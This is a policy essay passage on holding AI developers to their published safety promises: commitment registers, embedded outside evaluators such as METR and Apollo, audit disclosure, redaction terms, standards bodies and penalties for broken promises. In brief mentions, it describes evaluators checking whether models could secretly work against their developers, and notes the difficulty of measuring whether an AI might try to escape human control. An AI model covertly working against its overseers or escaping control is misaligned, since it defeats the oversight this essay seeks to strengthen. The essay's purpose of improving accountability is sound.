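The rewrite also has drawbacks. OpenAI may not have known in August 2024 what kind of study it would run, so a detailed entry could have committed its researchers to a worse design. A one-year deadline also favours a four-week trial over the longer research that OpenAI had called for in the card. A company could reduce both problems by setting one date for publishing a study plan and a later one for the results.

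A company may also rush out a poor study to meet a deadline. If the entry required only "a study", the company could survey 50 customers in the final week and mark the entry complete. The minimum standard in the evidence field is meant to prevent this. The company should also be able to extend the deadline if it gives its reason beforehand, because a good study is more useful than a poor one even if it arrives three months late.

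### Reporting on the last card's promises

Few people would look up a register on their own, so each new system card should list the promises still open from the previous card and give their status. In the GovAI proposal *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan recommends a similar routine for model specs, which describe how a company's models should behave. For every behaviour in the spec, the company would either publish test results in the system card or explain why it had none. It would also report how well the model followed the spec after release and keep a list of serious violations.

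A rule like this would let a company drop a promised study, but the company would still have to mention the study in its next card. No company appears to report on its system cards in this way. Anthropic has come closest with its roadmap, and hopes other developers will publish their own goals.

Chan warns that pressure to show good results could lead companies to write vaguer specs or leave out the difficult behaviours. The same could happen with promises. Chan answers that companies might still work on the difficult behaviours privately and describe their efforts once they succeed. This is less reassuring for promises, because nobody can hold a company to a plan it never published.

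A better approach is to require a register entry for every serious weakness the company admits in a model report, even if the entry reads "no work planned". The company could still promise nothing, but it would have to do so openly. It might respond by admitting fewer weaknesses, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice without access to the company's internal information.

### What an outside reviewer needs to see

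Outside reviewers used to have little access and few rights. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no right or responsibility to disclose the findings, and that nobody should call that work an audit. By 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, it could read internal documents and interview key employees.

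METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why reviewers need this much access. A model can cause harm inside a company long before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so testing the finished model comes too late. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works within an AI company.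 But the argument is even stronger for promises, because testing a finished model can't show whether the company ran a study it promised.

To check an entry in the register, a reviewer would need the project's plan and budget, its unpublished results, and a list of related studies that the company started or stopped. Without that list, a company could run three studies and publish only the most flattering one without the reviewer knowing. To check a promised safeguard, the reviewer would also need to know everywhere the company has switched it off.

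Access isn't enough if the reviewer lacks skill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Readers also need to know how the reviewer worked. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report include an "audit card" covering six subjects:

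- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated, and what would make the result out of date
- which methods they used
- what access, time and money they had
- how the company or another body chose and paid them
- who reviewed their work

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, written by developers and outside groups between 2023 and 2025. They gave each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators assessed, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the evaluations, but the low ones mean that readers had little basis for judging whether the evaluators were independent.

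METR has since disclosed more. It explained the redactions in its November assessment and, according to Bot Mutiny, reported that Anthropic didn't pay it but gave it free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. These disclosures cover much of what Staufer and colleagues asked for, although METR didn't call them an audit card.

### The first embedded evaluators

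In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which included verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

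Anthropic began giving METR this access within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has started talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than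 independent assessment.

Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. The published terms support this criticism, since OpenAI gives each evaluator access to some internal resources, depending on what the assessment needs. The pledge is best coded as partly kept for now, because OpenAI calls this a first phase and could widen access later.

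None of the assignments announced so far appears to include checking the promises in old system cards. Checking them would add little work for people who are already inside the company, and it would be easier in one way than their current job, which can produce uncertain estimates. After eleven weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

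Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR's wide range, on a question that should be easier to measure, supports this caution. But checking a register entry is simpler, because a reviewer can establish whether a company published a four-week trial by August without knowing how to measure the danger the trial was about.

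### Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

So far, the companies have chosen their own embedded evaluators. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

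METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times in 2026, most recently in its November review, so personal ties evidently haven't kept it quiet. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a critical report.

It is also unclear who would pay for outside assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for any of its assessments. METR relies on donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't avoid. This protects its independence, but donors may not be willing to pay for teams inside every large developer.

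Anthropic's plan with Accenture involves far more money. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Anthropic's October update says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so readers need to know how much of that business involves Anthropic's products. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

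Under a sounder arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control would use it to appoint reviewers for fixed terms. A company that disliked one review then couldn't hire a gentler reviewer for the next. Nobody appears to have tried this for AI. Anthropic's forthcoming policy proposal may address the question.

### What may the company keep secret?

When METR's team moved into Anthropic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both accounts were accurate, as the heavy redactions in November showed.

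Redaction has caused fewer problems on other subjects. In the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and that the public report indicated them accurately. The later assessment covered the pace of Anthropic's research, which competitors would want to know.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI puts some useful limits on what OpenAI can have removed from Apollo's findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule prevents a careless remark from being published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control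 over evidence that may exist only in employees' memories, such as the real reason a study was cancelled.

Most of a commitment register needs no such protection. A company has good reason to hide how its biological weapons filters work, but it rarely has good reason to hide that it promised to improve them by June and finished in August. The public version should always include each commitment's identifier, due date and status, and a reviewer should read any sensitive details. Chan similarly notes that a company can give a government customer a fuller document than it gives the public.

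### Who writes the standards?

A company can keep every promise it makes, and have an honest reviewer confirm it, without making anyone safer. For example, Anthropic could meet its data retention goal by writing an internal report and announcing that it would do nothing more. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is beginning to build the infrastructure for outside verification, but Gallagher argues that independent auditing can't solve this problem unless somebody also writes substantive rules for auditors to apply.

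Gallagher takes financial accounting as a model. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. Companies prepare their own accounts and auditors check them, but companies can't decide for themselves what counts as profit.

The comparison with accounting has limits, because accountants have far more experience of measuring profit than anyone has of measuring the risk from an AI model. In Gallagher's summary, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. This is a good reason not to fix danger thresholds in law, but it doesn't apply to rules about reporting. A standards board could now require a due date, minimum evidence and a closing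 statement for every promise, and wait to set thresholds until researchers understand the risks better.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators. According to Gallagher, the government would define the outcomes it wanted, and private bodies would compete to develop technical methods of achieving them, under government oversight. Competition could attract expertise that governments struggle to hire. But if AI companies could choose their regulator, they would have reason to pick a lenient one, so the plan would work only if the government was willing to cancel licences. No such regulator exists yet for AI.

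### Making a broken promise expensive

A company has the strongest reason to finish promised safety work when it wants to release its next model. If it justified one release partly by promising further study, it could agree not to release the next model while that study is overdue. Drug regulators get some of their power from a similar rule, but no AI company appears to have made this commitment. The nearest example is OpenAI's rule on halting work on a Critical model, which it only partly followed with Astra.

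A strict version of this rule could do harm, such as by delaying a model that is much safer than the one people already use. The company's board should therefore be able to grant exceptions, as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic's existing rule on board approval covers decisions justified by the danger from rivals' models, not overdue safety work, and there appears to be no public example of a board refusing approval. Because a board might approve every request, the published reasons are more valuable than the vote.

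Customers could use their contracts to hold developers to their promises, without waiting for a new law or a change of company policy. A hospital that buys an AI system could require the supplier to report any lapsed promise that affects the product, and keep the right to cancel the contract. Chan expects evidence that developers keep their promises to help them win customers in health care and government.

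A US executive order requires the language models that the government buys to be truthful and open about ideological judgements, and official guidance lists information that agencies can request from suppliers. As Chan points out, neither document goes beyond truthfulness and neutrality, so they give agencies little help in asking about an overdue study of biological risk.

Employees are usually the first to know that a project has stopped. Chan suggests that companies explain whether and when staff can report serious violations of a model spec, and the same policy could cover promises. Anthropic has an anonymous reporting channel and California has legal protections for staff, but the California law probably wouldn't cover a researcher whose study of emotional reliance was cancelled. Staff reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well the channel or the law works. A public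 register would help because any employee could see if the company had marked a cancelled project as "not yet due".

Fines are the hardest of these penalties to design. SB 53's maximum fine is small for the largest developers, but a much larger fine for missing a goal would encourage them to choose goals they were sure to meet. A fine for failing to report an outcome would create less of this incentive, because a company could avoid it by publishing a few honest sentences, even if the project had failed. Legislators could charge the fine for each day that an entry is overdue without an explanation.
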